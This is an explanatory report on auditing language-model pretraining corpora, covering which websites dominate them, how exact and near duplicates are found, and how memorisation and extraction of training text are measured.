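# Auditing pretraining corpora: dominant sources, duplicated text, overlap between datasets, and memorisation risk

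## What is audited in a pretraining corpus, and what is memorisation?

A pretraining corpus is the body of text on which a language model first learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The large open corpora hold trillions of tokens, most of them from the web, and nobody has read more than a small fraction of any of them. An audit identifies which websites supplied the text and measures how much of it repeats and how much also appears in other datasets. Developers run audits to decide what to keep. Outsiders run them because language models sometimes output their training text word for word, and they want to look for the cause in the corpus. Most audits cover open corpora because commercial developers rarely disclose what they train on, as Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues observed in *Dolma* (2024).

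### How a web corpus is built

Nearly all of these corpora start with data from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies a large sample of the web about once a month and releases each copy as a snapshot. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's snapshot holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (a host is a full network name, such as en.wikipedia.org) and 33.1 million registered domains (the wikipedia.org part). Only 0.7 billion of the page addresses were new to Common Crawl, so anyone who pools many snapshots collects many pages several times.

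The first step is to extract readable text from the web pages. Common Crawl offers both the raw pages and a ready-made plain-text version, but corpus builders often extract the text from the raw pages themselves. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish model, attributes this choice to the menus and boilerplate left in the ready-made text.

Filtering and deduplication come next, and between them they discard almost everything. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a count at each step for the web part of its corpus:

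| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Pages in 104 snapshots | 252.6 billion |
| After filtering | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact duplicates | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-duplicates | 9.8 billion |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

The filters drop spam and adult sites, pages that are too short or too long, pages full of symbols, and non-English pages. Non-English pages probably account for much of the loss. In Dolma, an earlier corpus from the same institute, the English filter alone removed 61.7% of the data by size. An exact duplicate matches another document character for character, while a near-duplicate shares most of its wording with another document, such as the same article on two sites with different headers.

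In the last step, mixing, builders add books, code, scientific papers and encyclopedias to the web text and choose how much of each to train on. The Olmo 3 training mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% are from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 6.9% from code. Mixing also reintroduces repetition. The Olmo 3 team dropped the web pages that its quality classifier scored lowest and repeated the best ones up to seven times, and the mix contains about three times as many code tokens as the pool they were drawn from. An audit of the deduplicated pool would therefore give quite different figures for repetition than an audit of the mix the model was actually trained on.

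A handful of corpora recur throughout the audit literature:

- C4 (2020): about 175 billion tokens of English web pages from Common Crawl, after cleaning by simple rules.
- The Pile (2020): 387 billion tokens from 22 sources, which *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) lists as including academic papers, books, code and web text.
- RedPajama (2023): an open reconstruction of the training data of Meta's LLaMA model, about 1.2 trillion tokens. A second version has 30 trillion tokens of lightly filtered web text.
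- SlimPajama (2023): the first RedPajama after further cleaning and deduplication.
- FineWeb (2024): web text from the company Hugging Face, 15 trillion tokens by the figure in *AICC* (2025).
- DCLM (2024): a pool of Common Crawl text and a smaller set, DCLM-Baseline, that a trained quality classifier selected from it.
- Dolma (2024): three trillion tokens of web pages, code, papers, Reddit posts, books and encyclopedias.

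### What an audit counts, and in what unit

Audits of pretraining corpora examine three properties. Source concentration is how much of the text comes from a few websites or publishers. Repetition is the share of the text that occurs more than once. Cross-dataset overlap is the share of one dataset that also occurs in another. Overlap has become a practical concern because developers now build corpora from other people's corpora. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), for example, had to deduplicate ready-made code datasets against its own crawl of GitHub.

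Each property has to be measured in some unit. An auditor can count documents (a web page, a paper, a code file), passages of some chosen length, tokens, or URLs, and the choice can change the result. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, ran sixteen analyses over ten corpora, including a ranking of the websites in C4. The top site is www.nytimes.com by number of documents but patents.google.com by number of tokens, because patents are long documents.

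The relative sizes of two sources can differ greatly depending on whether they are measured in documents or tokens. Dolma contains 377 million Reddit documents and 38.8 million scientific papers, so Reddit is nearly ten times larger by document count. By token count, it is only about a quarter larger, at 89 billion against 70 billion. Token counts also vary between models because they split words differently. Dolma contains 2.3 trillion ordinary words, or 3.1 trillion LLaMA tokens.

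When auditing for repetition, the most important choice is whether to compare whole documents or passages. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, the step that removed repeated passages cut the remaining text by 14% in size but barely changed the number of documents, because the repeated material was headers and footers in otherwise unique pages. Comparing only whole documents would have missed all of it. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a drop-down menu of month names that recurred 156,000 times in Common Crawl and that only a search for exact repeated strings found. Elazar and colleagues counted duplicate URLs and duplicate texts separately, because a news site's front page changes daily at the same address, while the same press release can appear at a hundred addresses.

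### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

People use "memorisation" loosely, sometimes for anything a model has learned. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025) proposes a narrower definition, under which a model has memorised a piece of training data when someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Regurgitation occurs when the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user intended it. Extraction is regurgitation that the user intended.

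Every extraction is thus a regurgitation, and every regurgitation shows that the model had memorised the text. But not every regurgitation is an extraction, and a model can memorise text that it never regurgitates. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare such text to the pages that Google Books keeps in its database but never shows to searchers, about one in ten of those it has scanned. They do not count an image generator's picture of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford as memorised, because no such picture was in the training data, even though the character is recognisable.

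Machine-learning researchers use "extraction" in a slightly different sense, to mean an experiment in which they prompt a model and see what training text it produces. They treat the result as a measure of memorisation because nobody can yet read a text directly from a model's weights.

### The 50-token test

The standard version of that experiment uses the definition from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). If a string *s* follows a prefix *p* of *k* tokens somewhere in the training data, *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context when the model, given *p*, produces exactly *s* under greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step. In the paper's example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the number is extractable if the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789".

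In practice the tester does the following:

1. Draw a passage of 100 tokens from the training data.
2. Give the model the first 50.
3. Let it generate 50 more by greedy decoding.
4. Count a success if all 50 match the original, and report the share of passages that succeed.

Researchers have settled on roughly 50 tokens as the minimum length that counts as evidence of memorisation. In the data Carlini and colleagues used, 50 tokens came to about 25 words, or 127 characters.

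All-or-nothing matching has an obvious weakness, and Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find*, give a neat example of it. They prompted the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 with the passage of *The Great Gatsby* that begins "They were careless people, Tom and Daisy". The model's greedy continuation matched the book except for an ellipsis where the book has a full stop. By the strict test that is a failure. A near-verbatim test, which tolerates a few edits, counts it as a success. A probabilistic test drops the single attempt and computes how likely the model is to produce the exact suffix $y_1,\dots,y_{50}$ after the prefix $p$:

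$$P(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{50} P(y_t \mid p, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

For the *Gatsby* passage this comes to about 14%, so a user who sampled repeatedly would see Fitzgerald's exact words roughly once in seven tries. That is high for a product of 50 token probabilities. If each were 90%, the product would be only about 0.5%.

The result also depends on the prompt. Carlini and colleagues tested a six-billion-parameter model on a sample that deliberately over-represents repeated text, since repetition makes extraction more likely. The same model completed 33% of the sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. The success rate is therefore a lower bound on what the model has memorised.

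The test can also overstate memorisation, because some text is easy to guess. To measure this effect, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from later entries it could not have seen. When the model had to produce only 10 tokens, it succeeded on 7.54% of the training passages, but the unseen passages implied a false-positive rate of 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be predictability. At 50 tokens the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, so the longer test finds less memorisation, but nearly all of what it finds is real.

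The same comparison shows that a model can memorise much more of a book than a user could feasibly extract, and a study might report either amount as "memorisation". For *The Da Vinci Code*, the team took a later Dan Brown book that was not in Llama 3.1 70B's training data and removed its quotations from older works. They used the highest probability the model gave to any remaining passage as the threshold for memorisation. Passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* exceeded this threshold, but it was so low that a passage just above it would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, a user could expect to get 12.3% of the book verbatim.

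### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to determine whether a given text was in the training data without having the model reproduce it. The test checks whether the model assigns the text a higher probability than would be expected if it had not been trained on it. That expected probability is hard to estimate because some texts, such as nursery rhymes, get high probability from any model, whether or not it was trained on that particular copy.

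The strongest attacks test whether a text was in a model's training data by training many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and checking which group the target model resembles. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters each. They measured how often the attack ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Under ordinary training conditions, the best score was 0.699, and the score for the billion-parameter model was 0.553. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey, also reports limited success against pretrained models.

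Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between the texts their attack could detect and the texts they could extract, so a low membership score is not good evidence that a model won't reproduce a text.

### The harms at stake

One harm of memorisation is the leak of personal data. Elazar and colleagues estimated that C4 contains 7.6 million email addresses and 19.7 million phone numbers. A model will not necessarily output a phone number that appears in its corpus, but if it has memorised the page, a prompt with the right opening words may be enough to elicit the number.

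Another concern is the reproduction of copyrighted text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorised most of the books. However, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that it could generate nearly the whole book when prompted with only the first few words. The legal consequences are unsettled. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model is a copy, in the statutory sense, of whatever it has memorised. Haviv (2026) notes that courts have relied on such technical findings although the relation between memorisation and legal copying remains unclear.

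The third harm is to anyone who relies on benchmark scores, which are too high if the training data contained the test questions and the model has learned the answers.

All three harms show up in models, but an audit measures text. It can find a dominant website, a high duplicate count, a large overlap with another dataset or a match with a test question. These findings are useful as warnings only if they predict what a model will reproduce or where its scores will be inflated.

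## How is it measured which websites dominate a corpus?

Source concentration is the easiest of the three properties to audit, at least on paper, because most web corpora store each page's URL next to its text. The auditor makes one pass through the corpus and keeps a tally:

1. Parse the URL and take out the host, such as forum.example.org.
2. Reduce the host to whatever counts as one source: the host itself, the registrable domain (example.org), or the company or person that owns it.
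3. Add one to that source's document count, and add the document's length to its token count.
4. At the end, divide each source's counts by the corpus totals and rank the sources.

Step 2 requires nearly all the judgement. In *Website Rank in Common Crawl's C4 AI Dataset*, the blogger Tietze (2023) looked up three of his own sites in The Washington Post's (2023) searchable ranking of the websites in C4. He found 190,000 tokens from forum.zettelkasten.de, 71,000 from christiantietze.de and 32,000 from zettelkasten.de. Grouped by host, these are three sources. Grouped by registrable domain, they are two, with 222,000 and 71,000 tokens, and grouped by owner, they are one, with 293,000.

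Finding the registrable domain requires a parser and a public list of the suffixes under which people can register names. Without the list, keeping the last two parts of the name would turn the University of Oxford's ox.ac.uk into ac.uk, which British universities share. Software such as TLDExtract consults this list. *Documenting the English Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used TLDExtract on C4.

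### From a ranking to a single number

A ranking of millions of websites needs a summary. Write $s_i$ for the share of the corpus that comes from source $i$, with the largest source first. Three summaries are useful:

$$C_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i \qquad\quad H = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^2 \qquad\quad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{H}$$

$C_k$ is the top-*k* share, the fraction of the corpus supplied by the *k* largest sources. $H$ is the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms control a market. It is also the probability that two tokens drawn at random come from the same source. If all *N* sources were the same size, $H$ would be $1/N$, so $1/H$ gives an effective number of sources, the number of equal-sized sources that would have the same index.

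Suppose a corpus has five sources with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Its index is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.28, its effective number of sources is 1/0.28, or about 3.6, and its top-2 share is 70%. A corpus with shares of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has the same top-2 share, but its index is 0.40 and it has only 2.5 effective sources. The top-*k* share doesn't show this difference because it measures only the combined share of the *k* largest sources, not how that share is divided among them.

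The index has the opposite weakness, in that small sources barely affect it. If the three sources with shares of 0.1 in the first corpus were replaced by 300 sources with shares of 0.001, the effective number would rise only from 3.6 to 4.0, although the corpus would draw on 302 websites instead of five. An auditor who cares about variety should also report the number of sources and their typical size.

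The audits described below give rankings and top shares. These are often enough to put bounds on the index.

### Domain counts across corpora

Elazar and colleagues designed What's In My Big Data? (WIMBD) as a counting tool and a search tool that other people could run on new corpora. The counting tool splits a corpus into pieces, tallies each piece on a separate processor and adds up the tallies. The counts are exact when the distinct values fit in memory, as website names do. Ten-word sequences are far too numerous for that, so the tool stores a short numerical fingerprint of each one, and two sequences will occasionally share a fingerprint. The search tool is an index that returns every document containing a given phrase. The team ran its analyses on a single machine with 224 processors and 882 GB of memory.

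The ten corpora include web text, academic papers, code and image captions. Only five have URLs that the team could count: C4, mC4-en (the English part of a multilingual relative of C4), OSCAR (another Common Crawl corpus), RedPajama and LAION-2B-en (a set of 2.3 billion image captions). For each website, the team counted both documents and tokens.

The largest source in mC4-en is google.com, with over 5% of the corpus's 3.9 billion documents, or nearly 200 million pages. In the raw snapshot for December 2025, google.com and all its subdomains supply only 0.07% of pages, according to Common Crawl's statistics. Either the older snapshots in mC4-en were very different, or its filters kept Google's pages at an unusually high rate. In LAION-2B-en, about 6% of the captions belong to images on cdn.shopify.com, a server that delivers product pictures for shops using Shopify's software. That percentage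 combines the many shops that Shopify hosts, and no single shop has a share close to it.

For RedPajama, Elazar and colleagues report that arxiv.org, the repository of scientific preprints, accounts for more than 12% of documents. This can't be a share of documents, because 12% of RedPajama's 930 million documents would be about 112 million, and arXiv held only a little over two million papers in 2023. The chart behind the figure counts tokens, and papers are long. RedPajama's table of website sizes is also almost identical to that of C4, one of its ingredients, with 15,658,463 websites against 15,668,300 and a median of 963 tokens per website against 964. The audit's tool therefore probably found URLs only for C4 and a few smaller ingredients. If so, 12% is arXiv's share of the tokens in the part with URLs, or around 2% of the whole corpus.

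### How flat is C4?

C4 is the best corpus for checking one audit against another, because three groups have published website counts for it, and all three agree on the order. Dodge and colleagues, ranking by tokens, put patents.google.com first and English Wikipedia second. The Washington Post had the same top two, followed by the document library scribd.com and the *New York Times*. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from fully independent counts, because all three used the copy of C4 that the Allen Institute for AI had rebuilt, and two of the institute's researchers, Jesse Dodge and Yanai Elazar, helped the newspaper with its count.

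The percentages are harder to reconcile. Elazar and colleagues put the top website below 0.05% of the corpus, whether measured by documents (the *New York Times*) or by tokens (Google's patent site). But Tietze copied a row from the newspaper's table that ranks washingtonpost.com 11th, with 55 million tokens, or 0.036% of the corpus. If both figures are right, the ten websites above the *Post* each make up between 0.036% and 0.05%.

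The 0.05% ceiling is probably too low for patents.google.com's share of tokens by a factor of around ten, perhaps because someone read a fraction as a percentage. Website sizes commonly fall in inverse proportion to rank, and under that pattern a website in 11th place with 0.036% implies a leader with about 0.4%. Differences in method don't explain the gap. Dodge and colleagues counted 156 billion tokens in C4, Elazar and colleagues counted 154 billion, and the *Post* kept patents.google.com as a separate entry. The ceiling is believable for the *New York Times*'s share of documents, where it allows for some 180,000 articles.

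On either figure, no website dominates C4. The *Post*'s reporters explain in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources that make AI chatbots sound* that they first asked the institute for the 1,000 largest domains, planning to sort them by hand. They then discovered that these held just 8% of the tokens, so they had to ask for all 15.7 million domains.

The top 1,000 websites' 8% share gives a lower bound on C4's effective number of sources, if we assume that the largest website has at most 0.5% of the tokens. The top 1,000 then add at most 0.005 × 0.08 = 0.0004 to the Herfindahl index. Every other website is smaller than the average of the top 1,000, which is 0.00008, so together the rest add at most 0.00008 × 0.92, or about 0.00007. The index is therefore below 0.0005, which means C4 has more than 2,000 effective sources.

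Some of this flatness comes from the crawler. Common Crawl warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its data because its crawler follows websites' instructions not to crawl them and tries not to overload their servers. The crawl therefore includes only a sample of a huge website's pages, though it may include all of a small website's.

Even when no website holds a large share of a corpus, tokens can be spread very unequally across websites. The median website in C4 has 964 tokens, roughly one page of text, while the average is about 9,800. The quantiles published by Elazar and colleagues imply that the smallest three-quarters of websites hold at most 13% of the tokens. The forum that Tietze looked up has 190,000 tokens, which places it well within the largest 1%.

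Dodge and colleagues found little overlap between the 25 largest websites in C4 and the 25 most visited websites. More than a tenth of the patents in C4 come from offices that require filings in a language other than English, and Google machine-translated these. Many older patents are scans that software converted to text, which introduced errors. The *Post* found two privately hosted copies of state voter registration databases, ranked 40th and 73rd, and an e-book piracy site ranked 190th.

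### Why documents and tokens give different answers

In C4 the choice of unit changes which website comes first. In a more specialised corpus it can change the whole picture. Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026), in *RefinedGAW*, processed 26 crawls of German university websites from 2012 to 2025 and ended up with 122 million distinct texts and 314 billion tokens. They counted web pages and PDFs separately:

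| | Web pages | PDFs |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from the eight largest hosts | 33.4% | 12.6% |
| Documents from the same hosts | 4.5% | 12.1% |
| Hosts that supply half of all tokens | 37 | 162 |

Counting documents and counting tokens give similar results for PDFs but not for web pages, where the leading hosts supply a third of the tokens but only a small share of the documents. The largest host alone has 9.3% of the web-page tokens in 0.09% of the documents. That is about 21 billion tokens in 100,000 pages, or more than 200,000 tokens per page, compared with a median of 337 for web pages in the corpus.

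The bounds on the Herfindahl index also show heavy concentration. Even if the seven next-largest hosts were all the same size, the web-page part would have fewer than 60 effective sources by tokens, compared with more than 2,000 for C4. The comparison is a little unfair because the crawls started from only about 150 university domains, but anyone training on the corpus would be badly wrong to treat it as an even sample of German universities. Idahl and colleagues make the same point and publish the source of every document so that users can cap or exclude the largest hosts.

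It is worth inspecting very long documents before ranking hosts by token count, because a host can rank higher when its files convert badly to text. In the PDF part of the corpus, an automatic check flagged severe repetition in 16% of documents, which hold 48% of the tokens. Nobody has checked the flags by hand, but much of the token count may come from failed text extraction.

Auditors can measure a website's share of a corpus in tokens or documents, depending on what they want to know. Token counts better measure how much of the training a source accounts for, because a model trains on every token. This holds only if the developer doesn't later repeat some sources more than others. To estimate how often a website's menus and footers appear in training, it is better to count documents, because these elements occur once per page regardless of its length. A source's share alone isn't enough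 to predict whether a model will memorise it, because a large source may contain no repeated text.

### Smaller languages and stricter filters

Measuring a corpus only as a whole can miss extreme concentration in parts of it. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) sorts the non-English pages from almost 100 Common Crawl snapshots by language and script, so Arabic in Arabic letters and Arabic in Latin letters count as two pairs. The resulting corpus has 5 billion documents across 1,868 language-script pairs. In 70% of the pairs, more than half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites.

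For about 1,300 written languages, a model would learn mainly from scripture and encyclopedia entries. A single ranking for the whole corpus would barely show this, because these languages have so little text compared with Russian or Chinese that their websites hardly affect the totals. An auditor of a multilingual corpus should compute the shares and the index separately for each language.

Quality filtering also changes which websites dominate, and it seems to favour large publishers. The cleaning rules for C4 show how this could happen without anyone intending it. They delete lines that do not end in a punctuation mark, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages that contain words from a blocklist. Newspaper articles pass these rules easily, but product listings and pages of short forum replies often fail them. Dodge and colleagues found that the rules cut the English part of the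 snapshot from 1.4 trillion tokens to 156 billion.

The rankings are consistent with this. The Washington Post found that five of the ten largest websites in C4 are news outlets. The ten largest domains in the raw snapshot for December 2025 include no news outlets. Blogspot leads that list, followed by Wikipedia and wordpress.org. But the comparison is rough, because the raw ranking counts pages in every language, C4's counts tokens in English, and the snapshots are more than six years apart, during which many newspapers began to block the crawler. A proper test would rank the same snapshot before and after filtering, in the same unit.

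The publisher Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, PCMag and IGN, reported in 2024 that large publishers make up a much greater part of datasets selected for quality than of the raw crawl. The company has a stake in that result because the more a model depends on publishers' work, the stronger their case for payment. It sued OpenAI in 2025 for training on its articles. The direction of the finding is plausible given how the filters work, but its size depends on the company's choice of which publishers to count and which datasets to compare.

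### What counts as one source

Most disagreements between website rankings arise from how the auditor grouped the URLs. Subdomains are the first problem. Elazar and colleagues used full host names, so they list patents.google.com and en.wikipedia.org. The *Post* merged mobile and language versions, which turned en.wikipedia.org into wikipedia.org and reduced 15.7 million domains to 15.1 million, but it kept patents.google.com (1st) and sites.google.com (85th) as separate entries. Its ranking therefore mixes host names and registrable domains. This was a sensible compromise for a newspaper, since readers think of Wikipedia as one site and of Google's patents as separate from its other services, but it prevents a line-by-line comparison with a stricter list.

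Hosting platforms cause larger distortions. In the December 2025 snapshot, blogspot.com is the largest registrable domain, with 0.89% of all pages, more than four times as many as wikipedia.org. Its pages are spread over 243,824 hosts, nearly all of them separate blogs, with an average of 79 pages each. If the ranking were by host, Blogspot would almost disappear from the top of the list, while Wikipedia, which has only 368 hosts, would stay near the top. Website builders such as Wix and Weebly follow the same pattern, each with tens of thousands of hosts and only a few pages per host.

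The blogs can reasonably be grouped by host or by registrable domain. A host ranking better describes the variety of the writing, because the blogs have different authors. The registrable domain matters more for continued access, because one company runs the platform and could close it to crawlers at any time. The choice between them is made partly by accident, because the suffix list has a separate section for platforms and software packages differ in whether they apply it. Common Crawl's ranking also includes entries such as spb.ru and uk.com, which look like large websites but are more like suffixes, since thousands of unrelated organisations have registered names under them.

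Common ownership, by contrast, makes a count by domain understate concentration. CNET and PCMag have different domains, and nothing in their URLs shows that one company publishes both. In the worked example, if the sources with shares of 0.3 and 0.1 had the same owner, the index would rise from 0.28 to 0.34 and the effective number of sources would fall from 3.6 to 2.9. An audit by owner therefore needs a list of who owns each domain, which someone has to compile by hand and keep current. None of the C4 audits attempted this.

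A corpus spread across many websites can look concentrated when its pages are grouped more broadly, such as by country. Dodge and colleagues looked up the server locations of 175,000 randomly chosen C4 pages and found that 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03% as many, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. A server's location is a poor guide to where a page's author is, because many websites rent server space abroad. Taken at face value, however, the 51.3% share alone puts the effective number of countries below four, while the effective number of websites is in the thousands.

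Deduplication affects which websites get credit for a text. When the same news-agency story appears on fifty websites and the developer keeps one copy, only the website that copy came from gets credit. Idahl and colleagues assign each text to a single main URL, although they also keep a record of the other addresses. In a corpus that still has its duplicates, such as RedPajama, where about half the documents are duplicates by the WIMBD count, all the websites get credit and the text counts many times. A domain ranking is therefore only meaningful if the auditor notes whether it was made before or after deduplication.

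Finally, a great deal of text has no URL. Elazar and colleagues could not rank websites for half of the corpora they examined, including The Pile, because the URLs were missing. Books have no URLs at all. Code usually comes from GitHub, which a ranking by website would treat as a single source, so it is more useful to rank code by repository or owner. For such material an auditor can use the developer's labels, such as "books" or "arXiv", but these are often too broad to reveal a dominant publisher. Even with a URL for every page, the *Post* could not categorise a third of C4's websites, mostly because they had gone offline, and it left them out of its ranking.

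## How are exact and near copies found among billions of documents?

Finding copies requires comparing documents, because nothing on a page shows whether the same text occurs elsewhere in the corpus. Comparing every document with every other is impractical at this scale. The Olmo 3 web pool held 12.8 billion documents even after exact deduplication, which makes about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs. A machine that checked a billion pairs a second would need about 2,600 years.

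To avoid comparing every pair of documents, practical methods compute short keys from each text so that copies tend to get the same key. They then find matches by sorting the keys or looking them up in a table. How the keys are made determines what counts as a copy.

### Exact copies of whole documents

A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. Identical texts always get the same number, but changing a single character produces an unrelated one. To find exact duplicates, an auditor hashes every document and groups those with equal hashes. Elazar and colleagues did this for their ten corpora with MD5, which produces 128-bit (16-byte) hashes. They estimated that comparing the texts of C4 directly would have taken over 800 GB of memory. The hashes of its 365 million documents take about 6 GB.

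Two different documents can in principle get the same hash. With 128 bits, the chance of any collision among *n* documents is about *n*²/2¹²⁹, or roughly 2 in 10¹⁸ for a pool of 38.7 billion. Elazar and colleagues checked for collisions by repeating their count with a different random seed, and none of the counts for more than seven billion hashes changed.

*Olmo 3* removed exact duplicates first within each Common Crawl snapshot, which eliminated 24% of the filtered documents, and then across all 104 snapshots, which eliminated another 43%. Most of the exact duplication in that pool therefore comes from combining snapshots, not from copies that were online at the same time.

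Hashing whole documents misses copies that differ even by a date or an extra space. One workaround is to hash only part of the text. RealNews, a corpus of news articles, was deduplicated by hashing the first 100 characters of each article and dropping any article whose hash had already appeared. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found that 13.6% of the articles in RealNews still had a near-duplicate there, often because two news sites had formatted the same agency story differently.

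### Bloom filters

At 16 bytes per document, a table of hashes for 38.7 billion documents takes about 620 GB. A Bloom filter does a similar job in much less space, at the price of some errors. It is an array of *m* bits, all 0 at the start, and it works as follows:

1. To add a document, compute *k* different hashes of it. Each hash points to one position in the array. Set those *k* bits to 1.
2. To check a new document, compute its *k* positions in the same way.
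3. If any of the bits is 0, the document is certainly new.
4. If all of them are 1, treat the document as a duplicate.

Step 4 can go wrong, because other documents may between them have set all *k* bits. After *n* documents, the probability of such a false positive is about

$$\left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^k$$

With 10 bits per document and seven hashes, the false-positive rate is 0.8%, and the filter for 38.7 billion documents takes 48 GB. But the builder has to choose the filter's size, *m*, in advance. If the corpus grows to twice the planned size, the false-positive rate rises to 14%. In deduplication, every false positive deletes a document that had no copy, and nobody can use the filter to check the decision because it stores no text.

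*PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) showed that the false-positive rate of *LSHBloom* (2024), a tool that keeps its records of near-duplicates in Bloom filters, rose once the corpus outgrew the planned capacity. The paper's own system stores exact keys on disk instead.

Bloom filters are popular with corpus builders. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports that Dolma's builders used them to remove repeated URLs, documents and paragraphs. According to *DataComp-LM* (2024), the released DCLM datasets also rely on a Bloom-filter method. Bloom filters are less useful to an auditor, because a plain one records only that a text has occurred, not how often.

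### Repeated passages and suffix arrays

Much repetition is in passages shared by otherwise different documents. Lee and colleagues found a 61-word sentence about wedding decorations 61,036 times in C4, although the builders of C4 had already removed repeated text. They built a suffix array to find such passages without knowing in advance where they begin or end.

A suffix of a text is everything from some position to the end. A suffix array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes, in alphabetical order of the suffixes. The word "banana" has six suffixes, which in alphabetical order are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana", so its suffix array is 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. Sorting puts suffixes that start with the same letters next to each other, which makes repeats easy to find. For example, the neighbours "ana" and "anana" both start with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice in the word.

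The steps are the same for a corpus. Lee and colleagues joined all the documents into one long string, built its suffix array, and went through the array once, marking every pair of neighbouring suffixes that began with the same 50 tokens. The work grows roughly in proportion to the size of the corpus, not to its square.

Lee and colleagues chose the 50-token threshold, which is also the length used in the standard extraction test, by first plotting how often a passage of a given length has an exact match elsewhere in the same dataset. Matches shorter than 10 tokens are common because they include ordinary phrases, and the curve flattens at about 10 tokens. The researchers then inspected 25-token matches, found none that seemed accidental, and doubled the length to be safe. A 50-token match is therefore very good evidence of copying, but the method misses many real copies between 25 and 50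 tokens long.

The main drawback of a suffix array is the space it takes up. The one for C4's 350 GB of text took 1.5 TB. A machine with 96 processor cores and 768 GB of memory built it in under 12 hours, then found the repeats in less than an hour. The text has to fit in memory, so builders of larger corpora split them up.

Splitting a corpus weakens the search for repeated text because copies in different parts are not compared. *Olmo 3* divided its web pool into more than 50 parts and searched within each for repeated strings of at least 500 bytes, or about 80 English words. If the documents were spread at random, a passage with only two copies had about a 2% chance of having both in the same part. The search would have caught menus and footers with thousands of copies but missed nearly everything that occurred two or three times. The 14% of text it removed is therefore a minimum estimate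 of the repeated text in the pool.

### Searching a compressed corpus

An auditor often starts with a particular passage, such as a test question or a paragraph that a model has produced, and wants to know how often it occurs in the corpus. A suffix array makes this search fast, but keeping one permanently for a web-scale corpus takes a lot of storage. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier index based on suffix arrays is six times the size of the text, the Elasticsearch index behind WIMBD's search tool is about twice the size, and its own index is 0.44 times the size.

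It is an FM-index, a structure from 2000 that biologists use to search genomes. It throws away the text and most of the suffix array, and keeps a rearranged copy of the text from which a program can recover both. The rearrangement, known as the Burrows–Wheeler transform, takes the suffixes in alphabetical order and writes down the character that comes just before each one. With "#" as an end marker that sorts before all letters, "banana" becomes "annb#aa". To count how often "ana" occurs, the program reads the query backwards:

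1. Three suffixes begin with the last letter of the query, "a". The characters before them are n, n and b.
2. Two of those are n, so "na" occurs twice. The characters before these two occurrences are a and a.
3. Both match the next letter of the query, so "ana" occurs twice.

The number of steps depends on the length of the query, not the size of the corpus. The rearranged text also compresses well, because the characters that precede similar suffixes tend to be the same. The "n" before "ana" is one example, and in English a "t" very often comes before a suffix that begins "he ". Xu and colleagues needed about 2.1 bits for each 8-bit byte of text, or 0.26 times the original size.

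That figure is the smallest the index can be, but reaching it would have meant discarding almost the entire suffix array, making it very slow to find the document containing a match. They kept every 32nd entry, which brings the index to 0.44 times the size of the text. They indexed 46 TB of text this way, including The Pile, DCLM-Baseline and three Common Crawl snapshots from 2025, in 50 days on a single machine. Counting the occurrences of a string of up to 10 characters takes at most 0.4 seconds. A string of 1,000 characters takes 25 seconds in DCLM-Baseline, mainly because the program has to read from disk at every step.

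### Near copies: shingles and Jaccard similarity

Copies on the web often differ slightly. Lee and colleagues found travel pages in C4 that were identical except for the airports, the dates and the number of flights a week. To find such copies, an auditor needs a measure of similarity that tolerates small changes.

The usual one starts by cutting each document into shingles, which are overlapping sequences of *n* words or tokens. With *n* = 5, the first shingle consists of words 1 to 5, the second of words 2 to 6, and so on. The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of distinct shingles they share, divided by the number of distinct shingles that occur in either:

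$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It is 1 when the sets of shingles are identical and 0 when they have none in common.

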